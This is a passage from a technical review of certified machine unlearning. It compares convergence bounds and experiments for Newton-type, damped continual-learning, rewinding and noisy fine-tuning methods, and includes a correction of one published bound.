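Here c is a constant of at most 1 that depends on the acceptance rule and the accuracy of the solver. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' bound, this one goes to zero as the data holder does more work. But F must have curvature of at least μ > 0 throughout the region the method explores. Also, r must be the minimum of F, so the retrained model must use the same penalty.

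A penalty strong enough to make the curvature positive everywhere can produce a very different model. In the two-well loss with s = 0, the curvature at the top of the hump is −1, so τ must exceed 1. With τ = 1.1, both wells disappear and the only minimum is at 0, where the hump was.

The bound also shows no benefit from using the Hessian. Its proof relies on each step making at least a fixed fraction of a gradient step's progress, so the rate depends on μ/β in the same way as gradient descent's. With curvatures from 0.1 to 10 and c = 0.1, the bound guarantees a thousandfold reduction in distance after about 13,800 steps, while gradient descent with step size 1/β needs 690. The method may converge much faster in practice than the bound guarantees.

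The experiments used forget sets that were not random samples, as when many people from one group ask for deletion. On CIFAR-10, the unlearned model's F1 score was 3.15 points below the retrained model's, compared with 9.28 points for Zhang and colleagues' method. On MNIST, the gaps were 1.37 and 4.18 points. Part of this advantage may come from differences between the retrained models used for the two methods.

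### Faster certificates for convex models

Doikov and Koloskova (*On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, 2026) study how many steps certified unlearning takes when the original and retrained models may be far apart. Their theorem covers linear models with convex losses, including logistic regression, so for a neural network it could apply only to the final layer. They report no experiments.

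The damping is proportional to the current gradient, so it is strong at the start, when the quadratic approximation may be poor, and weakens as the gradient shrinks. The last steps are therefore almost pure Newton steps. The damping matrix is the sum of aaᵀ over the retained inputs a, instead of the identity.

With a squared penalty, and leaving out constants, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy is

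- for gradient descent, (β/μ) · log(1/accuracy)
- for the damped Newton method, √(mP/(nμ)) + log(1/accuracy)

where P is the length of the gradient of the forgotten examples' average loss plus the penalty, at the trained weights. Doikov and Koloskova interpret P as the model's prediction error on the forget set. In gradient descent, β/μ multiplies the whole cost. In the Newton method, the difficulty of the deletion enters as a separate term, which is small if the forget set is small or the model already predicts it well.

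They conclude that the Newton count does not depend on the size of the inputs, but they measure μ relative to the retained inputs. For an ordinary penalty on the squared length of the weights, that μ shrinks as the inputs grow, so the count does depend on the size of the inputs, which enters under the square root. The method also needs retained inputs that span every direction, which rules out models with more weights than examples.

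The data holder adds less noise in directions where the retained inputs vary a lot and more where they vary little. The noise hides a gap equal to the square root of the summed squared changes in the retained examples' scores (the weighted sums of their inputs). Noise of this shape therefore disturbs the model's predictions less than equal noise on every weight would.

### Damping as part of training

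A damped unlearning step aims at a different target from an undamped retraining run. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* avoids this mismatch by using the same damping in training. Its setting is continual learning. For each new task, the model minimises

average loss on the task + (τ/2) · (squared distance from the previous weights)

If τ is larger than the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue, this objective is strongly convex even though the loss is not. Each task then has a single solution given the previous weights, so retraining without a deleted task also has a single result. The theorem needs curvature bounds only within the region the weights visit.

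Let μ be the smallest curvature, which may now be negative. Training on a task multiplies any earlier change in the weights by at most τ/(μ + τ). With τ = 1 and μ = 0.5, ten later tasks reduce a deleted task's influence to at most 1.7 per cent of its original size. With μ = −0.5, the factor is 2, so the bound on the influence grows about 1,000-fold over ten tasks.

The simplest certificate relies on this fading and adds noise to hide the remaining influence. A more accurate method stores each task's weight change and an approximate Hessian. To delete a task, it propagates that task's stored change through the damped Hessians of the later tasks and subtracts the result. For this method, τ must also cover the error in the approximate Hessians.

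The experiment split CIFAR-100 into 30 tasks. It used a pretrained ResNet-18 to extract features and trained only a three-layer head, with about 420,000 weights, on the tasks.

| Method | Computed bound | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.0899 | 0.0465 |
| Gauss–Newton Hessians | 0.0222 | 0.0040 |
| Diagonal Hessians | 0.0227 | 0.0037 |

Here the Hessian-based update's bound is a quarter of the bound for releasing the model without a correction, a reduction that Zhang and colleagues' method could not achieve. It is only about six times the measured gap, and with noise set by the bound, accuracy stayed close to the retrained model's. In another comparison, the Gauss–Newton version took 269 seconds and retraining took 951, but the stored information raised peak memory use from 0.9 to 5.7 gigabytes.

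The order of deletion requests also affects the final error. Deleting older tasks after newer ones produced about twice as much error as deleting the same tasks in the order they were learned.

These numbers depend on estimated constants, so they are guarantees only if the estimates hold throughout the region. The strong pull towards the previous weights also limits how much the model can learn from each task. This is still the most convincing of the non-convex results, because the retrained model follows the same restricted procedure and the bound passes the comparison with leaving the model unchanged.

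### Rewinding and noisy fine-tuning

First-order methods avoid the Hessian. *Descend or Rewind?* (Mu and Klabjan, 2025) compares two of them. Descent-to-Delete continues training from the final weights using only the retained set. Rewind-to-Delete returns to a checkpoint saved K steps before training ended and repeats those K steps on the retained set. Both add noise once, at the end.

Rewinding has a bound for non-convex losses, and its derivation shows where β enters. Consider the original run and a retraining run from the same starting weights, with batches matched as closely as possible. At each step, leaving out m of n examples changes the average gradient by at most 2Gm/n. The step also stretches any existing difference between the runs by a factor of at most 1 + ηβ, because the curvature could be as negative as −β. The differences build up over the first T − K steps. During the last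 K steps both runs use only retained data, so nothing new is added, but the existing difference can keep growing. The expected gap is therefore at most

2Gm((1 + ηβ)^T − (1 + ηβ)^K) / (nβ)

The theorem restricts the weights to a bounded region so that G exists. The table gives the bound for T = 1,000 steps with η = 0.01, G = 1 and 1 per cent of the data deleted.

| Steps repeated | β = 0.1 | β = 10 |
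|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 5 × 10³⁸ |
| 500 | 0.21 | 5 × 10³⁸ |
| 900 | 0.052 | 5 × 10³⁸ |
| 999 | 0.0005 | 4 × 10³⁷ |
| 1,000 (full retraining) | 0 | 0 |

Repeating more steps always lowers the bound, so rewinding has a lower bound than doing nothing. But the bound is small enough to use only if ηβT is small. At the edge of stability, ηβ is about 2, so the bound allows the difference to triple at every step.

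If the loss is convex and η is at most 2/β, gradient steps do not increase existing differences, and the bound becomes 2ηGm(T − K)/n. If the loss is strongly convex and η ≤ μ/β², each step multiplies old differences by at most √(1 − ημ). For curvatures from 0.1 to 10, the step size can be at most 0.001, and at that size a thousandfold reduction takes about 138,000 steps.

The printed bound for strongly convex losses, 2ηGm(γ^K − γ^T)/(nμ) with γ = √(1 − ημ), is wrong. Suppose nine retained examples have loss ½w², the forgotten example has loss ½(w − 1)², training starts at 0 and η = 0.1. After many steps without any unlearning, the expected gap is 0.1, but the formula gives 0.02. Adding up the differences step by step gives the valid bound 4Gm(γ^K − γ^T)/(nμ), which is 0.4 here.

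These results limit the average gap over random batches, not the gap in every run, so a certificate based on them needs more noise than usual. Mu and Klabjan bound the chance of a large gap with Markov's inequality, which divides the average by δ. At δ = 10⁻⁴, the noise is 10,000 times larger than for a bound of the same size that holds in every run. For Descent-to-Delete on strongly convex losses, they can bound the average squared gap, which reduces this factor to 100. However, random batches leave a squared error proportional to ηβ/μ² that further steps cannot remove.

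In the experiments, rewinding moved a network trained on hospital records towards the retrained model, while descending moved it away from both the original and the retrained models. On a ResNet-18 trained on faces, rewinding lowered performance on the forget set but barely changed the distance to the retrained model, and descending hardly changed the network.

Noisy fine-tuning, which Koloskova and colleagues proposed in 2025, needs neither β nor convexity. As Mu and Klabjan describe it, the data holder trains on the retained set with a penalty on the weights, clips each gradient to a maximum length and adds noise at every step. Clipping limits how far a step can move the weights regardless of the loss's curvature, so the method doesn't need a smoothness constant.

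Mu and Klabjan object that the resulting guarantee is weaker. It requires the model obtained by unlearning one subset to be hard to distinguish from the model obtained by unlearning another, but does not compare either with an ordinarily retrained model. A procedure that replaced every model with the same random weights would satisfy it. Low accuracy would reveal this, so the guarantee is informative only alongside a measure of how well the unlearned model performs.

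### Language models

None of these six papers reports a certified bound for a large language model. Bui and colleagues come closest. They tested their method on Llama-2-7B but gave no bound for the results. They fine-tuned about 1.06 million added weights to sort news articles into four topics, then removed one topic in three rounds. The random-batch version of the cubic method took 85 seconds per round, and retraining took 4,792. Accuracy on the removed topic fell from 98 to 16 per cent, while retraining reduced it to zero. The results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points.
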